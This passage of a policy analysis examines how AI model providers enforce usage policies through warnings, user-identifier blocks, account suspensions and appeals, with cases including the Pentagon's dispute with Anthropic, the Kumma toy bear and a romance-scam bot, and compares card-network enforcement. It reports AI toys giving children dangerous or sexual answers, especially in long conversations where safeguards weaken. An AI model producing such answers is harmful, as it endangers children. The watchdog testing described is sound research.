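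On a classified network, the prompts and outputs may be secret. Anthropic could read them only if the government allowed it, presumably through staff with security clearances, and Palantir couldn't pass them on without permission. Even with access, Anthropic might not be able to tell whether a request broke its usage policy. A request to find connections in a million phone records could be part of a foreign intelligence operation or of domestic surveillance, and telling which may depend on knowing where the records came from. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse some requests, but it would have to rely largely on the government or Palantir to learn how officials used the outputs.

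Anthropic also dealt with the Pentagon directly, under a $200 million contract signed in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides later failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access to the models for all lawful purposes.

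These positions conflict only over lawful uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out. Under the Pentagon's terms, the law would set the limits, and the government's own lawyers would interpret it first. Anthropic's terms would have added a contractual promise, though Anthropic would have had few ways to check whether the Pentagon was keeping it. The promise could still have influenced officials who knew about it and given a whistleblower something to cite.

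The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and prevents defence contractors from freely using it in their Pentagon work. This reversed the usual form of enforcement, in which a model provider threatens to cut off a customer. The decision also affected companies that might build products on Claude for the military.

The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On August 27, 2026, a federal judge in California struck down one of them (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

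On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national-security risk. The two rulings concerned different legal powers, so the first designation remained struck down. Anthropic disagreed with the appeals court and said it was considering further review.

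## Warnings, blocks and suspensions

The Pentagon could retaliate against Anthropic, but most customers have no such power. A tutoring company built on a provider's model has no product if the provider cuts off its access. Providers usually start with milder penalties, some of which affect only a single end user.

### OpenAI's penalties

OpenAI describes these penalties for traffic that looks dangerous, roughly from mildest to most severe:

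1. OpenAI delays an answer while it runs extra checks, and withholds it if the request fails them.
2. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails the customer a warning.
3. If OpenAI is highly confident that one end user broke the rules, it blocks that person's safety identifier, the code that the developer sends with each of their requests.
4. If high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the customer's whole organisation loses the model.
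5. OpenAI closes the customer's account.

OpenAI says that a notice about a delay for extra checks doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation. A warning is more serious, because OpenAI can permanently close an account if violations continue after the warning. The company offers the chance to correct a problem only for "some" violations, so it may skip the warning for others.

OpenAI introduced this system with GPT-5, and its guide still describes it in terms of that model. According to the guide, OpenAI currently blocks identifiers over suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A fifteen-year-old's request for a starvation diet also breaks OpenAI's rules but probably wouldn't lead to this kind of block.

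Under OpenAI's separate rules for cybersecurity, a customer loses access to the model only temporarily. OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back before "the 7-day period ends", so the seven days seem to be the length of the suspension, not a deadline for fixing the problem. If the developer sends user identifiers, OpenAI can suspend just the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. It doesn't promise the same review before suspending a whole organisation, although that affects far more people. For customers with zero data retention, it can also refuse individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

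Anthropic's penalties also range from warnings to termination, but it doesn't publish a comparable sequence or deadlines. Its warnings to API customers depend on the amount of violating behaviour across the customer's entire API account, according to *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

### One user among 50,000

Suppose an adult joins the tutoring app and asks it forty times a day how to make a nerve agent, while the other 49,999 users do nothing wrong.

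If the company doesn't send user identifiers, OpenAI can trace the forty dangerous requests a day only to the company, and emails it a warning. The company then has about a week to find the one user responsible, which might take minutes if it keeps logs for each account. If it has no logs, or nobody reads the email, OpenAI can cut off the company's access to the model, and all 50,000 users lose their tutor.

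If the company does send identifiers, all forty requests carry the same code, and OpenAI can block that code without affecting the company's other users. The company can also have OpenAI's notices sent automatically to its staff. OpenAI's *Webhooks* lists one type of notice for a warning about an identifier and another for a deactivation. An employee can then look up the code, read the company's record of the conversations and close the account.

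Even with identifiers, the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations, but identifiers make it much easier for OpenAI to judge whether the organisation has a problem. Anthropic doesn't say whether its account-wide threshold is a number of violations or a share of requests, and either would work badly for a large app without identifiers. In the earlier example, a classifier wrongly flagged about 1,000 of the tutoring app's million daily requests. The app would exceed a limit of 100 flags a day even if all its users were honest, while an app with 10,000 daily requests and the same error rate would stay under the limit with about ten wrong flags.

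A limit based on the share of flagged requests would treat the two apps equally, but forty requests about nerve agents would barely raise the tutoring app's rate, because they are only 0.004 percent of its traffic. Counting flags for each user solves both problems, as long as developers report user identifiers honestly.

The threat of losing all access to the model gives an honest developer a good reason to send the codes. If each user pays the tutoring company $1 a month, a week without the model would mean refunding nearly $12,000, and some customers would leave for good. Even if the chance were only 5 percent a year, avoiding it would be worth about $600 a year in refunds alone. Adding a code to each request might take a programmer a few hours.

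The same threat can make developers too strict with their users. A pupil brings in $12 a year, and an outage costs about a thousand times as much. A company that considers only money should therefore close a pupil's account if it sees even a one-in-a-thousand chance that keeping it open will cause an outage. It would close the accounts of many innocent pupils, including some writing essays on chemical weapons. Model providers could reduce this pressure by promising not to suspend a developer that investigates warnings properly, even if it sometimes decides in the user's favour.

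Suspending a developer's whole account makes more sense when the product itself is the problem, because blocking individual users wouldn't fix it. OpenAI, for example, suspended the maker of Kumma, an AI teddy bear.

### Keeping a blocked user out

An identifier block applies to a code rather than a person. If the man asking about nerve agents signs up again with another email address, the tutoring company's server gives him a new code and OpenAI treats him as a new user. He might send dozens more requests before OpenAI blocks him again. OpenAI therefore tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

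OpenAI can compare a new ChatGPT sign-up with the accounts it has already banned, but it can't do this for the tutoring app because it never sees the sign-up details. OpenAI suggests that developers require users to register and log in, perhaps through an existing Google or Facebook account, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. These checks would also keep out some legitimate users, since few fifteen-year-olds have a credit card. The tutoring company might do better to let schools create the accounts, because a pupil usually has only one school and can't easily invent another.

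Blocks can also affect too many people. If a class of thirty shares one login, they also share one code, so one pupil can get the whole class blocked.

Mistakes are hard to correct because OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. The tutoring company could restore a wrongly blocked pupil's access by issuing a new code, but to OpenAI this would look like a blocked user returning under another name, so a cautious company would ask OpenAI first. OpenAI could solve this by letting its staff lift blocks, or by giving developers an approved way to replace a code after a successful appeal.

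### The cloud host as a second enforcer

If the tutoring company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS can also suspend it, either for breaking the rules or for not answering questions about a suspected violation. AWS sends these questions to the email address on the customer's account. If that address belongs to a founder who left last year, the company may never see them and could lose its service even if it has broken no rule. Suspending customers for not replying is harsh, but otherwise those who had broken the rules would do best to stay silent.

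The suspension can cover one model or the whole of Bedrock. A problem with the tutor's use of Claude could therefore stop a different product that the company runs on another model. AWS doesn't describe any penalty for a single end user, so the tutoring company would have to find and remove an offending user itself.

Anthropic can also act through AWS, as it did in the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government's order covered only foreign nationals, but according to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic temporarily blocked all its customers to make sure it complied. The tutoring company's 50,000 users face a similar risk, because a supplier that has to exclude some people and can't tell who they are may exclude everyone.

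### Notice, reasons and appeals

A suspended company may not find out what it did wrong. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that OpenAI "may" give details and reasons when it acts. If OpenAI warns or blocks one of a developer's users, it makes a record available to the developer that includes the user's code and the type of notice. OpenAI's *Safety* shows that the record's field for a reason can be empty.

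A model provider could tell a developer which user was involved, when, and which rule it thinks the user broke, without revealing how its classifiers work. The developer could then check its own records and either remove the user or explain the mistake.

Some developers say they got much less than this. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a developer receiving a cybersecurity warning while building ordinary business software. The reply to the developer's appeal reportedly didn't identify the prompt, the rule, or what to avoid in future. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a developer of several consumer apps says OpenAI closed their account and suspects it was because of where the apps' users were located. These are individual allegations, and people who deserved their penalties also have reason to complain. Still, developers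 can't do much to prevent another violation if they have to guess which rule they broke.

A better-documented mistake occurred in April 2026, when Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) records that employees lost access to important workflows and data. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation*, Anthropic told the company that its team had reviewed the automated signals before revoking access. Anthropic later restored the accounts. Belo's chief technology officer said the suspension had apparently been a false positive, in which case human review didn't prevent it.

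Belo's only official way to appeal was an online form. Its technology chief also complained publicly on Twitter, and later suggested that this had helped. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that many other users claimed they had filled in the form for months without success. A small company with few followers might therefore wait much longer than Belo did. Anthropic now shows members of a suspended organisation a button to request a review, but warns that its replies are slower than usual.

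Published figures give little indication of how often developers are wrongly suspended. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. It doesn't explain the increase, which could reflect more users, more fake accounts or stricter enforcement. It also doesn't say how many of the banned accounts belonged to API customers.

Users appealed about one in 29 of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed about 11 percent of the bans they appealed. If it was wrong as often about the other bans, it made about 1.2 million mistakes in all. That estimate is probably too high, since someone who creates many fake accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban.

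Large online platforms reverse contested decisions at nearly three times Anthropic's rate. The EU's Digital Services Act gives platform users a right to complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in the Act's first two years, platforms reversed about 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users contested through the platforms' own complaint systems. But that figure includes post removals, which are different from account bans, and a low reversal rate could mean either that the bans were accurate or that the appeals were hard to win.

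OpenAI's headline figures can't be used for even this comparison, because they include no total for bans or appeals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 child-safety reports and several hundred government requests for data in the first half of 2026. Both companies publish separate reports under the Digital Services Act, but these leave out their APIs. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT, the developer forum and the video tool Sora. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only parts of Claude.ai. None of these publications shows how many developers lost access, how many identifiers OpenAI blocked, or how many end users lost a service because of someone else's violation.

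Those end users have the least protection. If OpenAI suspends the tutoring company during exam week, the 49,999 innocent users have no OpenAI account from which to appeal and no contract with OpenAI. They can ask the tutoring company for refunds, but it may struggle to repay 50,000 people at once when it has no product to sell. If OpenAI blocks a single pupil by mistake, it notifies the tutoring company, which may not tell the pupil.

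For less serious violations, a model provider could give the developer time to warn its users or move to another model. OpenAI usually gives seven days, which is enough for some of this if the developer reads the emailed notice. A provider can't reasonably wait a week while someone gets working instructions for a nerve agent, but it can refuse those requests immediately and still give the developer time to act.

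### Stolen keys and Microsoft's lawsuit

A company may also lose its account because of someone else's misuse. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, the forum user alabunskiy alleges that OpenAI closed a company's account although the company had used it only for three small website demos. The user suspects that someone stole an API key, and says OpenAI rejected the appeal without explaining what it had found. Someone replied on the forum, offering to look into the case.

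OpenAI asks customers who appeal to give the dates of any suspected unauthorised access and the steps they took to secure the account. A company with good logs could use them to show that its own server never sent the offending requests, but OpenAI would have to compare the logs with its own evidence, such as the internet address the requests came from, because a guilty company could delete the relevant entries. A company without logs can offer little beyond its own statement, and its contract makes it responsible for the account even if someone else sent the requests.

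Suspending the victim's account does little to stop the thief, who can switch to another stolen key. Microsoft instead sued a group it calls Storm-2139, alleging that the group used customers' stolen credentials to access AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and resold that access. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things.

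Microsoft filed the lawsuit under seal in December 2024 against ten unidentified people, and the court unsealed it the following month. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists it as a trademark case in the federal court for eastern Virginia. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) describes how Microsoft amended its complaint on February 27, 2025, to name people it accused of developing the group's tools. The four named defendants are Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

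The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft says that members then began blaming one another and that some posted personal information about the company's lawyers. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's own assessment, describes the result as cutting off the group's revenue and limiting its ability to misuse AI, but does not include how many buyers found another source.

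The case is a poor test of whether a company can enforce a usage policy against an ordinary user. Microsoft accused the group of breaking into customers' accounts as well as violating its rules, so it didn't have to rely on the rules alone. It could also seize a website and pursue a few organisers, whereas suing each buyer would have cost far more and achieved less. Microsoft said in 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad, but it mentioned no damages, final judgment or convictions in its later summary.

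## How application developers police their own users

Lawsuits and suspensions usually come after someone has misused a model. The application developer can often act sooner because it runs the product people type into. If a fifteen-year-old asks an AI tutor for a starvation diet, the tutoring company can check the message before sending it to the model, check the answer before showing it to the pupil, and have staff contact a parent. Model providers want developers to take such steps but require only some of them.

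### What model providers require and what they advise

| Safeguard | Required | Advised |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts | | OpenAI suggests having users register and log in |
| Moderation of prompts and answers | Anthropic, for products that serve minors | OpenAI and Anthropic, for other products |
| Limits on what the app can discuss | | OpenAI suggests narrowing what users can enter and what the model can return |
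| Human review of outputs | | OpenAI, especially where mistakes are costly |
| Review by a qualified person | OpenAI, for tailored advice that requires a licence; Anthropic, for certain high-risk uses, such as grading admission exams | Anthropic, for other sensitive information |
| Telling users they are talking to an AI | Anthropic, for consumer-facing chatbots | Anthropic, for other external products |
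| Extra safeguards for minors | OpenAI requires developers to keep minors safe and get parental consent; Anthropic requires age checks, monitoring and guidance for young users | OpenAI offers tools for detecting harmful content |

Several of the requirements describe a result and leave the method to the developer. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, asked OpenAI about companies that build children's products on its models. OpenAI cited its rule that developers must "keep minors safe" and its detection tools. The group couldn't establish whether developers have to use those tools (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, its annual report on toys). This flexibility makes sense, because a talking toy and a law firm's research assistant need different protections. But a developer may not find out that its protections were inadequate until something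 goes wrong.

Developers can also find it hard to tell which safeguards are compulsory. Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, a help page for developers, recommends telling users about the AI, but the usage policy requires it for every consumer-facing chatbot. A developer who read only the help page could break the rule by accident.

The same page calls developers "a second line of defense" and suggests using Claude itself as a filter. Suppose pupils send the tutor 100 forbidden requests a day, the model wrongly answers 10 percent of them, and the company's filter misses 20 percent of the bad answers. Two bad answers a day would then reach pupils instead of ten. This assumes that the filter is no more likely to fail where the model has already failed. If the filter runs on the same model, wording that gets past the model may well get past the filter too, and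 more than two bad answers would reach pupils.

Anthropic also says it periodically audits organisations that serve minors. It doesn't appear to have published any results, so outsiders can't tell how many organisations it has audited, what an audit involves or whether any have failed.

### The Kumma teddy bear

The best-documented failure of a developer's safeguards involves Kumma, a $99 talking bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. PIRG bought Kumma and three other AI toys to test in 2025, but one of the others, a small robot, couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough.

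The researchers asked the other three toys about dangerous household objects, drugs, violence, sex and religion. They tried both short exchanges and conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because a chatbot's safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI had acknowledged this problem with its own models that August. The toys didn't always give the same answer to the same question, so the results are examples of what they could produce and don't measure how often they failed.

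Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model on a web page. With GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes advising them to ask an adult. In longer conversations, it discussed sexual practices explicitly and brought up some of them itself. With a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match.

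Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way their researchers did, and some of the worst answers followed persistent questions. But they were surprised by how readily the bear escalated, and a three-year-old could easily ask where to find matches.

The other two toys did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model of the same name, refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, told researchers where to find matches but usually referred sensitive questions to a grown-up. It remembered little from one prompt to the next, which made it less engaging but also made its conversations less likely to drift. Unlike Kumma, both toys let parents set the child's age.

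Curio's privacy terms list OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its rocket may have used an OpenAI model as well. If so, the difference between the toys came largely from what each company had added. But PIRG couldn't confirm which models Curio and Miko used, and a better model could explain part of the difference.

PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later but did not disclose the terms. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit.

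A watchdog, not OpenAI or FoloToy, therefore exposed the problem. OpenAI says it runs classifiers to protect minors. They may have flagged some of Kumma's conversations before PIRG's report, but OpenAI hasn't said so. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) mentions advice on lighting matches as an example of what led to the suspension, but the detailed instructions PIRG quoted came from Mistral's model and never passed through OpenAI.

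FoloToy was in the best position to find these faults because it could have tested its Kumma bear with every model it offered. In Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, R.J. Cross, who oversaw PIRG's tests, argues that toy companies could easily have spotted many of the problems if they had looked harder. That seems right for Kumma, since a few employees could have repeated PIRG's tests in an hour each.

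### Which model Kumma used afterwards

FoloToy put its toys back on sale later that November, after what it described as a full week of review, testing and reinforcement. Its model selection page now listed two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, took this as a sign that the suspension was over. But neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had restored access, and it wasn't clear which model the bear used by default.

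When PIRG followed up for a report published in March 2026, OpenAI said that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1, according to Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

These two statements don't necessarily conflict. FoloToy may have advertised a model it didn't use, opened a new account under another name, or bought access through a reseller. It may instead have used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which need no OpenAI account, but then the GPT-5.1 label would have been wrong. The public evidence shows that Kumma used GPT-4o by default before the suspension, but not what it has used since.

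OpenAI could investigate this cheaply. An employee could buy the bear, select GPT-5.1, say an unusual sentence to it, and search OpenAI's recent traffic for that sentence. If the sentence turned up, OpenAI would know which account had sent it. The search could miss traffic that OpenAI doesn't store, including requests that go through another company's cloud, so finding nothing wouldn't prove that FoloToy was using a different model.

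Kumma has improved, whichever model it uses. PIRG found in December 2025 that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. FoloToy says it strengthened its moderation and added protections through its own cloud system. Those changes, a better model or both could explain the improvement. Either way, FoloToy had been selling the faulty bear to families, and apparently fixed the faults with a week's work after a suspension and a great deal of bad publicity.

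### Signing up to build a toy

PIRG's March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, examined what model providers ask a developer before granting access. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors.

The researchers then used three platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes on each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so Anthropic's question didn't stop the researchers from building one there. The experiment shows how easily a toy maker can start using a model, but not whether the providers would have noticed a real toy later, when thousands of children were using it.

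Anthropic permits products for minors if they have the required safeguards, so a developer who says "yes" when asked whether its product is for minors shouldn't necessarily be turned away. The answer mainly helps Anthropic decide which companies to audit. Cross told Futurism that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they are making a product for children. A developer could lie, but that would give Anthropic a clear reason to close the account later.

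Google's written policy is stricter. It forbids developers to use its AI in products intended for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys for sale online that were advertised as using its Gemini models. The year before, PIRG had found a case study published by Google that seemed to imply Gemini helped provide the safeguards in products from Miko, which markets its robot for children aged five to ten. Using Gemini to check another model's answers is different from letting a child talk to it, and may be a good idea, but Google's rule, as PIRG describes it, doesn't obviously distinguish between the two.

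OpenAI's position is harder to explain, because it told PIRG in 2025 that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, yet it allows several toy makers to build on them. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG linked more than 20 toys to ChatGPT, though some may be using the name only to attract buyers. OpenAI says that its rules apply to every developer and that it acts against those who break them. Cross objects that this leaves child safety to "unvetted third parties". The objection is strong, because OpenAI hasn't released its own chatbot for young children and so asks small toy companies to solve a problem it has chosen to avoid.

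### A campaign bot and a tool for romance scams

In January 2024, OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up that makes chatbots imitating real people. A political group had hired Delphi to build a bot that spoke as Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. The bot told visitors that it was an AI, but OpenAI prohibited both political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent.

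OpenAI suspended Delphi's account shortly after the *Washington Post* reported on the bot and pointed out OpenAI's ban on campaigning. Delphi almost certainly knew what the bot was for, since a client had ordered it for that purpose. Detecting the breach did not require a classifier, because the bot was on a public website.

Anthropic itself found a very different application, a bot on the messaging service Telegram designed to help with romance scams, in which a fraudster pretends to love someone to get their money. According to Anthropic's August 2025 threat report, the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as a model with high emotional intelligence.

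A watchdog or journalist was much less likely to discover this bot than to discover Kumma. Its users were mostly scammers, who had no reason to complain, and their victims saw only affectionate messages with no sign of which software had written them. Anthropic, however, could see the messages to many victims together.

### What works on each kind of developer

A developer that is willing and able to police its users mostly needs to know which user triggered a warning and why. It can then deal with that user itself, and a threat from the model provider to suspend the whole company adds little.

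Other developers want to prevent misuse but don't know how. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, found that every AI toy it tested had safeguards around sensitive topics, but 27 percent of the toys' outputs were unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. Alilo, which makes a toy bunny for children as young as three, said in December 2025 that it was carrying out a rigorous review after PIRG found that the bunny gave sexually explicit answers. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the bunny gave such answers again and told researchers where to find bleach and knives.

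The model provider could do more of the work for these companies by offering a version of the model for young children, with a filter that developers can't turn off, and requiring toy makers to use it. One good filter could then protect children in every toy built on that model, and toy makers wouldn't have to create their own. But some developers would stop testing their products because they assumed the provider had already done it. The provider could reduce this risk by requiring a test of the finished toy, including conversations of an hour or more, before the toy goes on sale.

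Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is unable to fix a problem or isn't trying very hard. Alilo's second failure fits both explanations. FoloToy's quick improvement suggests that it could have done better all along but lacked a strong enough reason. Suspension works well on companies like that, and a provider could distinguish them from companies that need help by setting a deadline and repeating the test.

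Advice and user identifiers are useless against the developer of a scam bot, so the model provider has to close the developer's accounts and make it difficult to open new ones. The developer can also be hard to identify. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a message for people in a self-harm crisis. Nobody could find out who made the toy, so even if the maker was careless rather than malicious, a watchdog couldn't send it a warning.

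### Switching to another model

Suspending a developer has limited effect mainly because the developer can switch to a different model. Kumma's owners could already choose Mistral on FoloToy's web page, so losing OpenAI would have removed some options without disabling the bear. In the Delphi case, the political group said it had asked for the bot to run on open-source models instead. Delphi took the bot down after the suspension, perhaps because it needed OpenAI's models for its other customers.

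Switching to another provider's model can take very little work, especially through a gateway that already carries several companies' models. Suspension therefore stops misuse of one provider's model, but the misuse may continue on another. The product can even become more dangerous if the replacement model refuses less. A toy maker suspended by OpenAI might choose an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, and then nobody outside the company would be monitoring the toys' conversations.

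Suspension still harms the developer. FoloToy stopped selling its toys for over a week in the run-up to Christmas, and the publicity may have done more damage than the loss of GPT-4o. The scam bot's advertising suggests that criminals also care which model they get. If the best replacement wrote less convincing romantic messages, some of the bot's customers would presumably leave.

Model providers could make it harder for banned developers to switch providers by sharing a list of those they have banned. This would help against scammers, who could otherwise move from Claude to GPT in an afternoon, but it would also make mistaken bans much worse. When Anthropic wrongly suspended the Argentine company Belo, Belo could have gone to a competitor. With a shared list, the same mistake might have shut it out of every major model. Each entry would therefore need strong evidence, and developers would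 need a quick way to appeal. Banned developers could also still use open-weight models.

Because a retailer controls the sale, a toy maker can't get around its ban simply by switching models, such as from GPT to Mistral. On November 23, 2026, more than 150 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. By December 3, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Amazon said that brands selling AI toys must first get its approval and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports Fairplay's complaint that Amazon had missed a few toys.

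Amazon's action was also less precise than OpenAI's. The brands it removed included Alilo, whose bunny had failed PIRG's tests two years in a row, and Curio and Miko, whose toys had shown much stronger safeguards than Kumma in 2025. If Amazon removes careful and careless companies alike, companies gain little by being careful. Amazon could correct this by publishing its requirements and readmitting toys that pass an independent test, but Fairplay says it is still unclear how approval will work. Toy makers can also sell elsewhere, as FoloToy did in 2025 when it shipped Kumma from its own website.

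## How card networks enforce rules through banks

A toy maker that Amazon turns away can sell from its own website, but it will almost certainly need to accept Visa and Mastercard there. The card networks have rules about what businesses may sell. They face much the same problem as model providers because they have no direct contract with most of those businesses, so they enforce the rules by making the businesses' banks pay for violations.

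### From the network to the shop

When someone buys a $20 game online, the shop is the *merchant*. The merchant's bank, called the *acquirer*, collects the money from the buyer's bank, called the *issuer*. The *card network* connects the two banks and sets the rules. Small merchants often sign up with a *payment facilitator*, such as Stripe, rather than directly with an acquirer. The facilitator arranges card payments for many merchants through its own acquirer.

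Visa publishes rules for its financial institution clients and refers merchants to their agreements with their acquirers, the banks that handle their card payments. Acquirers must pass Visa's rules on in those agreements, much as a model provider's customers pass on its usage policy. Visa's (2024) risk guide for acquirers also requires each merchant to recognise Visa's right to limit or end its agreement with the acquirer, so Visa can have a merchant cut off without ever having dealt with it directly.

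Card network rules differ from AI contracts mainly in who has to pay first. Mastercard's June 2026 rules (Mastercard, 2026) make the acquirer responsible for its merchants' violations, including those of merchants that a payment facilitator signed up. Mastercard fines the acquirer, which then tries to recover the money from the merchant. If the merchant has disappeared, the acquirer bears the loss. An indemnity from a small AI developer may be worth very little, but an acquirer is usually a bank that can afford the fine and can't easily do without Mastercard.

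An online store that takes payments for other people's goods must verify the identity of each seller and its main owners, sign a contract with each seller, and monitor what its sellers offer. The store is also liable for what they do.

### Checks and registration

Before signing a merchant, the acquirer must verify that it is a genuine business, protects card data and obeys the law. According to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*, acquirers must now also scan a new merchant's website before processing its payments. They have 72 hours to investigate certain warning signs, such as issuers' reports of scams. The requirements took full effect in July 2026.

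Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) also requires acquirers to register some kinds of online merchants, including sellers of adult content, gambling, medicines, tobacco and cryptocurrency. The acquirer must give Mastercard the owners' names, every web address and a detailed description of what the merchant sells, and one of the acquirer's officers must certify that the information is correct. Registration costs $500 a year. Mastercard can charge an acquirer up to $10,000 for failing to register a merchant, and much more if the acquirer still doesn't register it after a warning. Visa has a similar programme, in which acquirers certify every quarter that their high-risk merchants comply with the law.

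Registration helps the network decide which merchants to watch, though it doesn't make them honest. Model providers could easily do the same, for example by requiring developers to register any product for children. Anthropic already asks developers whether their product is for minors.

### Visa's ratio of fraud and disputes

Card networks learn about many problems from cardholders. Someone who doesn't recognise a charge, or who paid for something that never arrived, can dispute it through the issuer and may get the money back. Issuers also report payments they believe are fraudulent. In its Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, or VAMP, Visa (2025) combines the two in a monthly ratio for payments made without the card present:

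VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

Since April 1, 2026, Visa has classed a merchant in the United States, Canada, the EU or the Asia-Pacific region as "excessive" if its fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 and equal at least 1.5 percent of its settled transactions. An American online shop with 900 fraud reports, 700 disputes and 100,000 settled transactions in a month would exceed both limits, with a total of 1,600 and a ratio of 1.6 percent. Before April, the shop would have been under the ratio limit, which was 2.2 percent.

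The 1,600 reports may involve fewer than 1,600 payments, because a payment counts twice if the issuer reports it as fraud and the cardholder also disputes it. Visa also excludes disputes that the merchant resolves early through approved services. If the shop had settled 200 of its 700 disputes that way, its total would have been 1,400 and its ratio 1.4 percent. This exclusion helps customers who complain, but it also lets a dishonest merchant stay under the limit by paying them off.

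Checkout.com, a payment processor, says in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* that the fee for an excessive merchant is $8 for each dispute or fraud report. The fee for the shop's month would therefore be $12,800, although Visa charges nothing the first time in twelve months. TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative* explains that Visa bills the acquirer, which may pass the fee on to the merchants that caused it.

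The acquirer also has limits, which are much lower than the merchant's. Visa classes an acquirer as "above standard" at 0.5 percent across all its merchants and "excessive" at 0.7 percent. Suppose the shop's bank has other merchants with 900,000 transactions and 3,600 fraud reports and disputes, a ratio of 0.4 percent. With the shop included, the bank has 5,200 out of a million, or 0.52 percent, which is over the first limit. Even if the shop cut its own ratio to 1.4 percent, the bank would still be at exactly 0.5 percent. Dropping the shop would immediately bring the bank back to 0.4 percent, so the bank has a reason to drop it even though it is within the merchant limits.

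Visa calls a merchant excessive only if its fraud reports and disputes exceed two limits, one on their number and one on their ratio to transactions. This keeps Visa from punishing a business merely for being big, but it also means that a shop with 1,400 fraud reports and disputes out of 20,000 transactions, a ratio of 7 percent, isn't considered excessive.

### Fines for illegal content

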